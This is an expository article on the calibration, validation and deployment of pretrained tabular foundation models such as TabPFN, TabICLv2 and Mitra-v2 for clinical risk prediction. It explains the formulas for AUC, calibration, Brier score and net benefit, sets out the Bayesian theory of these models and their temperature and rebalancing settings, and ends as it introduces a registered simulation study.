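# Pretrained tabular foundation models in clinical risk prediction: calibration, validation and safe deployment

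## What a clinical risk prediction is and how it is judged

A clinical prediction model turns facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, into the probability of a health outcome. Diagnostic models estimate the chance that the patient has a condition now. Prognostic models estimate the chance of a later event, such as death within 30 days or a heart attack within ten years. Doctors use both kinds to decide whom to refer, test or treat. Many such models exist. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for reporting them, counts at least 731 studies of covid-19 prediction models from the first twelve months of the pandemic.

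The probability matters because somebody acts on it. A surgeon treating an ovarian tumour must choose between a conservative operation and an advanced one meant for cancer before anyone knows whether the tumour is malignant. The ADNEX model estimates the chance of malignancy, and experts often recommend advanced surgery when that chance is 10% or more. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that surgeons who adopt this threshold accept up to nine advanced operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour. They therefore value the benefit of advanced surgery on a cancer at nine times the harm of needless advanced surgery. Clinicians from different countries put the acceptable threshold anywhere from 5% (19 needless advanced operations per cancer) to 40% (three for every two cancers).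 These are medical judgements, and no search through the data can replace them. The common habit of picking the threshold that maximises sensitivity plus specificity amounts to assuming that a missed cancer and a needless advanced operation are equally bad.

Most clinical models are equations that statisticians fit to the records of past patients. A tabular foundation model is a large neural network already trained on very many tables, usually artificial ones. A user gives it the records of past patients with their outcomes (the context) and a new patient's record, and it returns a risk without further fitting. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, names TabPFN as the first to be widely used, and TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2 as two others at or near the top of current benchmarks. These models are attractive in medicine because of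 the problems with small samples. A flexible algorithm fitted to two hundred patients, perhaps twenty of whom had the event, will overfit, meaning that it will learn chance patterns in those patients along with any real ones. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, say that with a small data set it can be reasonable to develop no model at all. A pretrained network that needs no tuning seemed to offer a way around this, and early clinical studies of TabPFN, which Ebrahim reviews, reported that it ranked patients at least as well as logistic regression and boosted decision trees. But good ranking is not enough, because a surgeon who uses a 10% threshold also needs the predicted risk to be accurate.

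### The measures and their formulas

Suppose the test data contain N patients. Patient i has a predicted risk pᵢ and an outcome yᵢ, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

*Discrimination* is how well the model ranks patients. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), also known as the c statistic. Take every possible pair of one patient with the event and one without. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the patient with the event has the higher predicted risk, with ties counting half:

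AUC = (pairs ranked correctly + ½ × tied pairs) / (patients with event × patients without)

A model that ranks patients at random has an AUC of 0.5, and one that ranks them perfectly has an AUC of 1. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 when researchers tested it on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, of whom 434 had cancer. The AUC depends only on the order of the predicted risks. Van Calster and colleagues point out in the 2024 guidance that dividing every ADNEX risk by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, although no woman would then reach the 10% threshold. For the same reason, they reject using any AUC cut-off to decide whether a model is useful.

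*Calibration* is the agreement between predicted and actual risks. Its two classic summaries come from a small logistic regression on the test patients, with risks on the log-odds scale, logit(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)]. For the calibration intercept a, the analyst fits

logit P(yᵢ = 1) = a + logit(pᵢ)

and for the calibration slope b,

logit P(yᵢ = 1) = a′ + b × logit(pᵢ).

An intercept of 0 means that the predicted risks are right on average. Below 0 they are too high, and above 0 they are too low. A slope of 1 means that the spread of the risks is right. Below 1 the risks are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low, which is the usual sign of overfitting. Above 1 they are too close to the average. The direction is easy to get backwards, and a supplementary table to the 2024 guidance does so, contradicting the main text. For ADNEX the slope was close to 1, at 0.93, but the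 intercept was 0.81, and the test data had 23% more cancers than the sum of the model's predicted risks.

The intercept and slope can both be perfect while the risks go wrong somewhere in the middle of the range. To catch that, analysts draw a smooth curve c(p) of the observed event rate against the predicted risk and compare it with the diagonal. Austin and Steyerberg (2019), in *The Integrated Calibration Index (ICI) and related metrics for quantifying the calibration*, condensed the plot into one number, the average vertical gap between curve and diagonal:

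ICI = ∫ |x − c(x)| φ(x) dx, which in a sample is (1/N) Σ |c(pᵢ) − pᵢ|

Here φ is the distribution of predicted risks, so a gap counts in proportion to the number of patients who fall in it. They illustrate why this weighting matters with four models of 30-day death after a heart attack, built on 9,298 patients and tested on 6,932 later ones. Judged by the largest gap anywhere on the curve, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) looked best, at 0.066 against 0.227 for a logistic regression with curved effects. But the regression had the lower ICI, 0.013 against 0.027, because its large errors were at predicted risks that hardly any patients had. Machine-learning papers more often report the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the gaps over groups of patients instead of along a smooth curve. Neither measure shows whether the predicted risks were too high or too low.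 Both are also estimates because, as Ebrahim stresses, a real patient's true risk can't be observed, only whether the event happened.

The *Brier score* mixes discrimination and calibration. It is the mean squared distance between risk and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better, but the score depends on the event rate π. Giving every patient the risk π scores π(1 − π), which is 0.25 at an event rate of 50% and 0.029 at 3%, so a low score for a rare outcome doesn't by itself show that a model predicts well. The Brier score is strictly proper, which means that the true risks have the best expected score. Accuracy (the share of patients classified correctly) lacks this property at most thresholds. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected the ADNEX risks for the test population, calibration improved (the ICI fell from 0.094 to 0.014), but accuracy at the 10% threshold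 fell from 0.79 to 0.69, so choosing by accuracy would have meant keeping the less well calibrated risks.

None of these measures contains the surgeon's nine-to-one judgement. *Net benefit* does. Let t be the threshold, TP the number of patients at or above it who have the event, and FP the number at or above it who do not. Then

Net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

At t = 10% the weight t/(1 − t) is 1/9. ADNEX estimated a risk of at least 10% for 578 of the 894 women, of whom 414 had cancer and 164 did not, so its net benefit was 414/894 − (164/894)/9 = 0.443. A model has to beat both treating nobody, which has a net benefit of 0, and treating everybody, which here means advanced surgery for all 894 women and has a net benefit of 0.428. The difference of 0.014 between ADNEX and treating everybody is equivalent to about 14 more cancers correctly operated on per 1,000 women, with no more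 needless operations. Since reasonable clinicians disagree about t, researchers usually plot net benefit over the plausible range, here 5% to 40%, and call the plot a decision curve.

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025), the final version of the 2024 guidance, narrows 32 candidate measures to a core set of four: the AUC, a smoothed calibration plot, net benefit with its decision curve (or a comparable measure of utility), and a plot of the predicted risks of patients with and without the event.

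### Two models that rank patients identically

An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. Of 1,000 patients, 500 have a true risk of 6% and 500 have a true risk of 20%, so about 30 in the first group and 100 in the second will have the event. Model A predicts risks of 6% and 20% for the two groups, while Model B predicts 12% and 40%.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
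| AUC | 0.655 | 0.655 |
| Calibration intercept | 0 | −0.93 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.86 |
| ICI | 0 | 0.13 |
| Brier score | 0.108 | 0.130 |
| Net benefit at a 10% threshold | 0.056 | 0.033 |
| Net benefit at a 15% threshold | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| Net benefit at a 30% threshold | 0 | −0.071 |

The AUC is the same because both models put the same 500 patients on top. (The ties matter here. Leave them out of the count, as the formula printed in the 2024 guidance does, and both models appear to score 0.42, worse than chance.)

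At a 10% threshold, doctors using model A treat the 500 patients at 20% risk. Of these, 100 will have the event and 400 will not, so the net benefit is 0.100 − 0.400/9 = 0.056. Model B puts every patient above 10%, so doctors treat all 1,000, and the net benefit is 0.130 − 0.870/9 = 0.033, the same as treating everyone without a model. Compared with model A, model B finds 30 more events but adds 470 needless treatments, or nearly 16 for each extra event. A 10% threshold means accepting at most nine.

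B's Brier score is also worse than the 0.113 obtained by giving every patient the average risk of 13%. How much harm B's inflated risks do depends on the treatment threshold. At 15%, both models select the same patients, so the inflation does no harm. At 30%, model A correctly selects nobody, while B selects 500 patients for treatment whose true risk is 20%, and its net benefit falls below that of having no model. Correcting ADNEX's sizeable underestimation of risk also made little difference at a 10% threshold, raising net benefit only from 0.443 to 0.444.

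Something close to model B has existed in practice. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) describe a study that tested two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk on two million British patients. QRISK2 had an AUC of 0.771 and good calibration. The NICE Framingham model had a slightly higher AUC, 0.776, but overestimated risk. At the usual 20% threshold, QRISK2 would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while NICE Framingham would have selected 206.

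### How much calibration is enough

In *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues set out four levels of calibration, each of which implies the ones before it.

Mean calibration requires only that the average predicted risk equal the event rate, so a model that assigns every patient that rate satisfies it. Weak calibration requires a calibration intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. This is stricter, but an ordinary logistic regression always achieves it on the data used to fit it, even when the equation badly misrepresents how risk varies with the predictors. In one simulation, the outcome depended on the logarithm of a biomarker, but the fitted model used the raw value. The intercept was 0 and the slope was 1 in the 10,000 development patients, yet the smooth calibration curve still deviated from the diagonal.

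By "calibration", most people mean moderate calibration. A model is moderately calibrated if 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the event, and likewise for every other predicted risk, or P(Y = 1 | predicted risk = r) = r in the notation of *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*. Strong calibration requires predicted and actual risk to match for every combination of patient characteristics. For example, a model that predicts 20% for two equally large groups with real risks of 10% and 30% can be moderately calibrated, but it is not strongly calibrated if its predictors tell the two groups apart.

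Strong calibration is the level an individual patient would want, but Van Calster and colleagues call it utopian. Just four predictors with three values each give 81 combinations, and in a sample of 100 patients many of these contain only one person. In their simulation, even a correctly specified model built on 10,000 patients visibly missed the true rates, and the points fell on the diagonal of the calibration plot only when the model was built on ten million. Researchers can draw separate calibration plots for a few subgroups, which tests somewhat more than moderate calibration until the subgroups become too small for the plots to be readable.

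Fortunately the moderate level is enough for one guarantee. Take patients with predicted risk r in a moderately calibrated model. A share r of them have the event, so treating one of them adds on average

r − (1 − r) × t/(1 − t) = (r − t)/(1 − t)

to the net benefit. For everyone at or above the threshold this is zero or more, so using the model is at least as good as treating nobody. For everyone below the threshold it is negative, so leaving them untreated is better than treating all. Hence a moderately calibrated model can never do worse, in expected net benefit, than either default. Weak calibration carries no such guarantee. The guarantee also has limits of its own. It holds in the population where the calibration holds, and it sets a floor: in the same simulations the true model still had a higher net benefit than the moderately calibrated one.

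Checking for moderate calibration requires many patients. Van Calster and colleagues recommend at least 100 with the event and 100 without for the intercept and slope, and 200 of each for a smooth curve. In their simulations, a model built on 10,000 patients had a slope of 1.00 when they tested it on 10,000 others, but a slope of 0.75, with a standard error of 0.27, when they tested it on only 100. Someone who saw only the second result would have wrongly concluded that the model was overfitted. At an event rate of 3%, getting 200 events takes about 6,700 patients, so sample size matters when a study of a rare outcome claims good calibration.

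### Which patients, and which question

A calibration slope or net benefit means little unless the reader knows which patients the researchers tested the model on. Different kinds of test support different conclusions.

| Kind of test | Patients | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent performance | The development patients themselves | How closely do the risks fit outcomes the model already had? |
| Internal validation | Patients of the same population, through splitting or resampling the data | How much of the apparent performance was overfitting? |
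| Temporal external validation | Later patients at the same place | Does the model survive changes in patients and practice? |
| Geographic external validation | Patients of other hospitals, regions or countries | Does the model work elsewhere? |
| Prospective study | New patients, with a risk computed before the outcome | Does it work on the data that staff have at the moment of decision? |
| Trial of impact | Patients treated with and without the model, preferably at random | Do patients fare better when clinicians use it? |

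For a tabular foundation model, the development patients are those in the context. Apparent performance, measured on those same patients, is almost worthless because the network has already been given the outcomes it is predicting. Internal validation removes that problem. Testing on a random fifth of one hospital's records is still internal validation, however many patients it contains. The test patients share the event rate, laboratory and referral habits of the rest, so the average predicted risk will usually be about right and only the calibration slope is informative.

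Calibration tends to fail in external validation. The 2019 article by Van Calster and colleagues includes a typical case, a model for obstructed coronary arteries in patients with chest pain. Its developers used 5,677 patients from 18 European and American centres, 31% of whom had the disease. When the model was tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, its risks were too high, with an intercept of −1.04, even though the disease was more common there, at 44%. The risks were also much too extreme, with a slope of 0.63. Nobody could have predicted these errors from the development data. External validation also requires that the model stay unchanged. For a tabular foundation model this covers the context as well as the network, because a hospital that swaps in its own past patients has made a new model, and an earlier external validation no longer applies to it.

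None of the tests on stored records can show what happens once doctors respond to a prediction. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a model can have good discrimination and calibration after deployment and still harm patients, through self-fulfilling prophecies. For example, a model may give a group of patients a poor chance of benefiting from a treatment. Doctors then withhold it, the patients do badly, and the prediction looks accurate, even if the treatment would have saved some of them. Comparing predicted with observed outcomes cannot reveal this harm. Detecting it requires comparing decisions and outcomes with and without the model. Net benefit is not enough either, because it assumes that treating a true positive does good.

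### Reporting a study and appraising it

Two documents set out what readers should expect from a prediction study, and both apply to any kind of model, from regression to neural networks. TRIPOD+AI covers reporting. Collins and colleagues drew up its 27 items (52 with sub-items) after two survey rounds, with 170 and then 200 respondents, and a consensus meeting. The list replaces the 2015 original. Authors should state whom the model is for and when in a patient's care it should be used, justify the sample size, explain how they handled missing values, and name every performance measure and why they chose it. They should report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups, and compare the test patients with the development patients. If they adjusted the model after testing it, they should report the adjustment and the adjusted model's results.

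One item that is awkward for tabular foundation models requires authors to provide the full model, as a formula, code or other usable object, so that others can compute risks for new patients. A logistic regression can be written as a one-line formula. For a tabular foundation model, authors would have to provide the exact version of the network, its settings and the context, which consists of patient records.

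TRIPOD+AI does not prescribe methods, and Collins and colleagues say it is not a tool for appraising quality. A paper can report every item clearly and still describe a bad study. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is designed for judging the study itself. It gives assessors 16 questions on how researchers developed a model and 18 on how they evaluated it, grouped into four domains: participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis. For an evaluation, assessors judge the risk of bias, meaning systematic error in the reported performance in either direction. They separately judge applicability, meaning whether the patients, predictors and outcome match the use they have in mind, since even a flawless study of intensive-care patients may have little bearing on a general ward.

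Two recent reviews used the tool. *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes* answered each question on a scale from yes to no, and rated a whole domain of an evaluation at high risk of bias if any answer in it was "no" or "probably no". *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* assessed whether the patients were representative, whether the predictors would be available when a clinician needs the risk, and how and when the researchers measured the outcome. In the analysis, it assessed sample size, missing data, overfitting and leakage.

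Leakage is a particular concern with pretrained models. Moons and colleagues define it as information from model development entering the evaluation, which makes performance look better than it is. With an ordinary model, the cause is usually a careless split of the data. With a pretrained network, the test data may also have been part of the pretraining data. Networks trained only on artificial tables avoid this second problem, but some developers also use real public tables. Ebrahim excluded one such model from a comparison because its training tables might have overlapped with the clinical data sets in the test.

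## How a pretrained tabular model computes a risk, and what its training guarantees

TabPFN, TabICL and Mitra are prior-data fitted networks (PFNs), a design that Müller, Hollmann and colleagues introduced in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021). Developers train these models on millions of artificial tables, each with its own made-up relation between columns and outcome.

### Training on artificial tables

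The developers begin by writing a program that generates random tables. They call it the prior because the kinds of table it produces, and how often it produces each, amount to assumptions about real tables. *TabICLv2* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) describes its prior in detail. For each table, the program chooses the number of rows and columns and generates a random network of causes and effects, in which each variable depends on earlier ones through a randomly chosen function, such as a linear or quadratic function, a tree or a small neural network. It then gives the starting variables random values, one set per row, and calculates the rest. Some of the results become the table's columns and one becomes the outcome. The others stay hidden and act as noise, so two rows can match in every visible column and still have different outcomes, as two patients with identical charts can.

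The program discards tables in which a simple tree model can't beat a constant guess, and tables whose columns and outcome have no common cause. It discards about 35% of the classification tables in the first stage of training.

Mitra-v2 uses a mixture of seven generators. In *Mitra-v2 Technical Report*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) chose the weights by hand, giving 35% to each of the two cause-and-effect generators and 6% to each of the five based on decision trees. Neither prior uses patient data.

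In each training step, the computer generates a batch of tables, hides the outcomes of some rows, and has the network compute a probability for each hidden outcome from the remaining rows. It then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the *log-loss*, which for one row is −ln q if the event happened and −ln(1 − q) if it did not, where q is the predicted risk. Over the whole of training, the quantity to minimise is

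ℓ = E[−log q(y | x, D)]

Here D is the context, x is the new row, y is its hidden outcome, and the average runs over all tables the prior can generate.

This loss is lowest on average when the predicted probability equals the actual frequency of the event. If 20% of a certain kind of row have the event, predicting 20% for all of them gives an average loss of 0.500 per row, compared with 0.545 for predicting 10% and 0.592 for predicting 40%.

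### One pass over the context and the new patient

After training, the developers freeze the network's weights. To get a risk, the user passes the context and the new patient's record through the network once. In TabPFN-3.5 and TabICLv2, this pass has three stages. The network first converts each value, column by column, into a list of numbers that reflects where the value lies in that column's distribution. It then condenses each patient's row into a single list of numbers. Finally, it relates the rows to one another through *attention*, which computes, for each row, how much weight to give each context row.

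For TabPFN the final step is easy to interpret. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), a technical report from the company that develops TabPFN, gives the formula for the previous version, and TabPFN-3.5 keeps the same kind of output:

p = (1/H) Σₕ Σₙ αₙ₍ₕ₎ yₙ

The outcome yₙ is 1 if context patient n had the event and 0 otherwise. The weight αₙ₍ₕ₎ is what attention head h (one of H parallel calculations) gives to that patient, and each head's weights add up to 1. The risk is therefore a weighted share of events among the context patients. When the outcome is rare, it depends on the weight the network gives to a few patients. For example, if six of 200 context patients had the event, equal weights give a risk of 3%, but a new patient's risk is 15% if those six together receive 15% of the weight.

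Mitra-v2, by contrast, keeps a separate list of numbers for every cell of the table. Each of its 12 layers applies attention across rows and then across columns, and a linear output layer then produces the probabilities.

### Why the risks should be calibrated on average

Let θ stand for everything that defines one artificial world: its web of causes, its functions, its event rate. If θ were known, the new patient's risk would be p(y|x,θ). It isn't known, but the context makes some worlds more plausible than others, and Bayes' theorem turns this into a probability p(θ|D) for each. The best available prediction averages over all of them:

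p(y|x,D) = ∫ p(y|x,θ) p(θ|D) dθ

Statisticians call this the posterior predictive distribution.

Suppose the prior contains only two kinds of hospital, equally common, with event rates of 10% and 30%, and no patient characteristics. The context holds ten patients, two of whom had the event. The probability of this record is 0.1² × 0.9⁸ = 0.0043 in the first kind of hospital and 0.3² × 0.7⁸ = 0.0052 in the second, so the posterior probabilities of the two kinds are 45% and 55%. The predicted risk is 0.45 × 10% + 0.55 × 30%, or about 21%.

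For realistic priors, the integral is intractable, so a PFN is trained on log-loss instead of computing it. Müller and colleagues proved that this loss, ℓ, equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) from the posterior predictive to the network's output, plus a constant that does not depend on the network. The loss is therefore lowest when the two distributions are equal, and if the network is flexible enough to represent the posterior predictive, the best possible weights reproduce it exactly.

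Calibration follows in one line. Take all the cases, over all tables from the prior, in which such an ideal network returns the risk r. Then

P(Y = 1 | q = r) = E[p(Y = 1 | x, D) | q = r] = r

This is moderate calibration in the sense of Van Calster and colleagues. But it holds on average over tables drawn from the prior, and may not hold for one hospital's table. In the example, 21% is the average risk over all hospitals with two events in ten patients, but the true risk is 10% in some of them and 30% in the others. With 100 patients, ten of whom had the event, the posterior probability that the hospital's true risk is 10% exceeds 99.99%, and the predicted risk is 10%. A pretrained network's predictions therefore still depend on the size of the context, and when it is small they depend heavily on the developers' prior.

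Müller and colleagues tested how closely a trained network matches the exact Bayesian answer, using Gaussian processes, a family of smooth random curves for which that answer is available. The network's means and intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones, and the match improved as they trained it on more tables. *Universal priors* (2026) found much the same in another estimation problem, with a prior kept small so that the exact answer could be computed. Both results concern priors far simpler than those behind the current models, for which no exact answer is available for comparison.

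*Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (Kang, Lee and Cheng, 2026) shows in theory how a network could do this, by constructing weights with which successive attention layers carry out the steps of a standard iterative solver for Gaussian processes. The error in the predicted mean and variance shrinks exponentially with the number of layers L, in proportion to exp(−(1 − ρ)L), where ρ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the data. Dividing the range of a continuous outcome into bins adds an error that grows with the bin width, but this does not affect yes-or-no outcomes. The construction shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training on tables generated from causal models and decision trees finds them.

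Depth may also matter less in practice than that formula suggests. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, Cannistraci and Vogt (2026) replaced half the transformer blocks of eight models with a single linear map and tested them on 171 data sets. The median AUC fell by at most 0.002. This is good evidence about ranking but not about calibration, which AUC does not measure.

### Where the guarantee ends

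According to Müller and colleagues, Bayesian prediction is valid where the prior fits, but nobody has shown that intensive-care records resemble the random networks of functions used to generate training tables. Qu and colleagues designed their prior mostly from general principles, because testing every detail would be impractical and could overfit the test tables. They found that the choice of prior matters a great deal, as TabICLv2 performed worse than its predecessor when retrained on the predecessor's tables. They also filtered out uninformative tables, which may matter in medicine too. If the training tables nearly always contain a usable signal, a network might spread its predicted risks too widely when a hospital's predictors carry almost none. This is a conjecture, but it gives users with weak predictors a reason to check the calibration slope.

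**Approximation error.** Training stops after finitely many tables and the loss is averaged over all of them, so large errors on an unusual kind of table add little to the average loss. The loss is particularly insensitive to errors in low risks. If the true risk is 3%, predicting 2% misses a third of the expected events but raises the expected log-loss only from 0.135 to 0.137. A network can therefore be close to optimal on its training objective and still make errors that matter to a clinic predicting a rare outcome.

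The size of the context is another source of error. The first stage of TabICLv2's training supplied about nine tenths of its roughly 35 million tables. Each table in that stage had 1,024 rows, of which 30% to 90% served as context. Later stages used larger tables, and the smallest context in any stage had about 300 rows, which matches the documented minimum of 300 that Ebrahim cites. A study with 200 patients falls below this minimum, but the software will still return a risk.

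Very large contexts cause the opposite problem, because ordinary attention spreads its weight more thinly as rows are added. Qu and colleagues built a test in which the correct answer depended on a single context row among up to 15,000 of the other class, similar to a very rare event. Accuracy stayed at 100% with their version of a correction that sharpens attention as the context grows, but dropped without such a correction. Prior Labs adopted this correction in TabPFN-3. Kang and colleagues found, in their simpler setting, that networks with unnormalised attention failed outside the range of sample sizes used in training. Networks with normalised attention remained stable, although their error still grew with the size of the context.

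**A different population.** For each artificial table, the usual prior draws the context and the new rows from the same distribution. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) points out that a PFN can therefore fail silently when the new patients differ from those in the context. In the earlier example of two kinds of hospital, a model given 100 patients from a 10% hospital predicts a 10% risk for a patient in a 30% hospital. Adding another thousand patients from the first hospital doesn't change the prediction, and nothing in the calculation reveals the mistake.

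Qu and colleagues leave such shifts to future work. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the report on the current version, describes a prior that includes tables whose new rows come from a different group than the context. Training on these tables can make a network's predictions less confident under shift, but the guarantee then covers only shifts of the kind and frequency that the developers generated, not the specific differences between one hospital and another.

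### Settings applied after the network

The software adjusts the network's output before the user sees a risk, and here the arithmetic is exact.

The *softmax temperature* T divides the log-odds:

logit(p′) = logit(p) / T

At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.9 all risks move away from 50%. A risk of 30% becomes 28.1%, a difference that would hardly matter. A risk of 3% has log-odds of −3.48, which become −3.86, or a risk of 2.1%. This removes almost a third of the predicted events, because among 1,000 patients at a true risk of 3%, about 30 will have the event and the model predicts 21. If the network's risks were perfectly calibrated, this setting alone would give a calibration slope of 0.9 and, for outcomes well below 50%, a positive calibration intercept. It would also raise a treatment threshold of 10% to an effective 12.2%, the original risk a patient needs to reach a displayed risk of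 10%.

*Rebalancing* treats the two outcomes as if they were equally common. If 5% of patients have the event, this multiplies every patient's odds by 95/5 = 19. A risk of 10% has odds of 1/9, which become 19/9, a risk of 68%.

| Risk from the network | With temperature 0.9 | Rebalanced from 5% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | 16.1% |
| 3% | 2.1% | 37.0% |
| 10% | 8.0% | 67.9% |
| 30% | 28.1% | 89.1% |
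| 50% | 50% | 95.0% |

Rebalancing adds ln 19 = 2.94 to every patient's log-odds. Risks that were perfectly calibrated before rebalancing would then have a calibration slope of 1 and an intercept of −2.94. If doctors treated patients above a predicted risk of 10%, they would treat everyone whose actual risk exceeds 0.6%. Someone who knows about the rebalancing can recover the original risks by dividing the predicted odds by 19.

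Neither setting changes how the model ranks patients by risk, so the AUC stays the same. TabArena, a benchmark on which the developers of all three current models report results, scores yes-or-no outcomes by AUC, so a model could rank first there even if its risks were rebalanced as if half the patients had the outcome.

Prior Labs offers rebalancing as a quick option for metrics that weight both classes equally, but warns in its documentation that it can reduce overall predictive power. The option should be off when the goal is to estimate a risk. The same shift occurs if the user discards patients without the event from the context until the classes are equal. The system that Tao and colleagues ran in their benchmarks similarly balances the context. When a table with a yes-or-no outcome has more than 16,384 rows, it places only a class-balanced sample of them in the context at prediction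 time. For a hospital with 200,000 past patients and a 5% event rate, full balance would mean 8,192 patients with the event and 8,192 without. Unless a later step undoes the shift, the predicted risks would be far too high.

Temperature is harder to notice because it has a default value, which is 1.0 in TabPFN-3.5 and 0.9 in TabICLv2. Mitra-v2 has no such setting. In Ebrahim's simulations, switching between 0.9 and 1.0 changed the calibration intercept by about 0.2. Earlier versions of TabPFN used 0.9 by default, and Prior Labs now warns users not to carry that value over from old code. It explains the change by reference to continuous outcomes, where a sharper temperature biased the predicted mean, and not to rare clinical events. Prior Labs' Python package now loads TabPFN-3.5 by default, but the documentation of tidymodels, a collection of R packages, still lists a default temperature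 of 0.9 for TabPFN, so a researcher working in R should set the temperature explicitly.

The software can also tune the temperature automatically, using patients held out from the context, and Prior Labs recommends this for users who need well-calibrated probabilities. Adjusting the temperature can correct risks that are too far from 50% or too close to it. But because it only scales the log-odds, it generally cannot correct risks that are consistently too high or too low.

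All these systems can also average several passes, for instance with the columns in a different order each time, and the averaging method affects the predicted risk when the passes disagree. Suppose two passes give 2% and 20%. Averaging the probabilities gives 11%, while averaging the log-odds gives odds of 1 to 14, or 6.7%, so the two results fall on opposite sides of a 10% threshold. The R interface averages probabilities by default, while the example configuration for TabICL averages log-odds. Passes will seldom disagree this much, but the choice of method belongs in a study's methods section.

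### The current models compared

| | TabPFN-3.5 | TabICLv2 | Mitra-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Prior Labs | Inria and Probabl | Amazon |
| Parameters | 220 million | About 28 million | 75.7 million |
| Pretraining tables | Artificial | Artificial, about 35 million | Artificial, about 28.7 million |
| Size | Up to 1 million rows and 6,000 columns supported | Pretrained on contexts of about 300 to 48,000 rows, up to 100 columns | Pretrained on contexts of 160 to 5,120 rows, up to 50 columns |
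| Passes or copies averaged | 8 | 8 | 8 fine-tuned copies in the developers' benchmarks; 1 in Ebrahim's study |
| Temperature | 1.0 | 0.9 | None |

The table sizes given for TabPFN-3.5 are those the company supports, while those for TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2 are those covered in training. Both TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2 can run on larger tables. Qu and colleagues processed a million rows with TabICLv2, and Tao and colleagues cut wide tables down to 256 columns before using Mitra-v2. Hardware can limit table size further. In Ebrahim's study, Mitra-v2 could not process 3,000 patients with 30 predictors on a graphics card with 6 GB of memory.

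In the developers' benchmark tables, "default" Mitra-v2 means a system that fine-tunes the network on the user's own data, for 50 steps unless the user changes the setting, and then averages eight such copies. Tao and colleagues state that this is not prediction from context alone. Ebrahim's simulations used the network without fine-tuning, so the benchmark rankings are for a different procedure. The posterior predictive argument doesn't apply to the fine-tuned system, because its weights are no longer those that minimise the loss over the prior. Fine-tuning may well improve the predicted risks, but that has to be shown with data.

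A missing value in hospital data can be informative, because doctors order tests for a reason. TabPFN-3.5 fills a gap with the average of that column in the context and adds a marker that the value was missing. TabICLv2 fills in the average without a marker. Doctors tend to measure blood lactate when they suspect that a patient is seriously ill, so the average of the measured values is the average of a sick group, and TabICLv2 assigns it to patients whom nobody thought sick enough to test. The marker lets TabPFN-3.5 use the absence of a test as information, but its risks may then depend on local habits of ordering tests, which differ between hospitals and change over time. Qu and colleagues name markers as a possible improvement to TabICLv2 that they have not yet explored.

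Models also differ in how they receive categorical variables such as admission type. In Ebrahim's study, TabPFN-3.5 and TabICLv2 received them as categories, but Mitra-v2 received integer codes because its interface has no option for categorical variables. These codes impose an order that may be meaningless.

Many clinical papers used earlier versions of these models. The first TabPFN handled only numerical tables with up to 1,000 rows, and version 2 extended this to 10,000 rows and to categories and missing values. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) introduced a deeper network and a variant fine-tuned on 43 real data sets, so that variant's prior is no longer purely artificial. The first *Mitra* (2025) mixed several generators, but its training contexts had at most 512 rows and 16 columns. A calibration result for one version does not transfer to its successor, because the prior, the network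 and sometimes the temperature have changed.

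## Simulations in which each patient's true risk is known

The log-loss argument implies that predicted risks are calibrated on average over artificial tables, but it does not establish how far off they will be for one table of a few hundred patients. Hospital records allow only a rough estimate of that error because they show whether a patient died, but not the patient's true risk. An analyst therefore has to pool patients with similar predictions and count the deaths. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a risk of 20% and 25 of them die. Chance alone commonly moves that count by four in either direction, so the model may be right or well off. The analyst would need about 6,100 patients to estimate the death rate at this one level of risk to within a percentage point.

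The noise also biases the usual summaries, the ECE and the ICI, upward. Both average absolute gaps, so chance gaps don't cancel out, and even a perfect model scores above zero on a finite sample.

In a simulation, the researcher writes a formula that turns a patient's characteristics into a risk p\*, generates artificial patients, computes p\* for each, and then draws each outcome at random with that probability. The model under test receives the characteristics and outcomes of the development patients, as it would in a hospital, but the researcher can compare its predictions for new patients with p\*. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2024) point out in *An evaluation of sample size requirements for developing risk prediction models* that only a simulation allows this comparison. The drawback is that real illness may not follow the researcher's formula.

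### A registered comparison of eight methods

Ebrahim tested TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2 in this way in October 2026. He registered the protocol on 8 October, before the main run, and his scripts could not start without a record of the registration. The protocol contained no predictions, but it fixed the measures, the comparisons and the rule for each verdict. With eight methods, dozens of scenarios and several measures of calibration, making these choices afterwards could have allowed him to support almost any conclusion.

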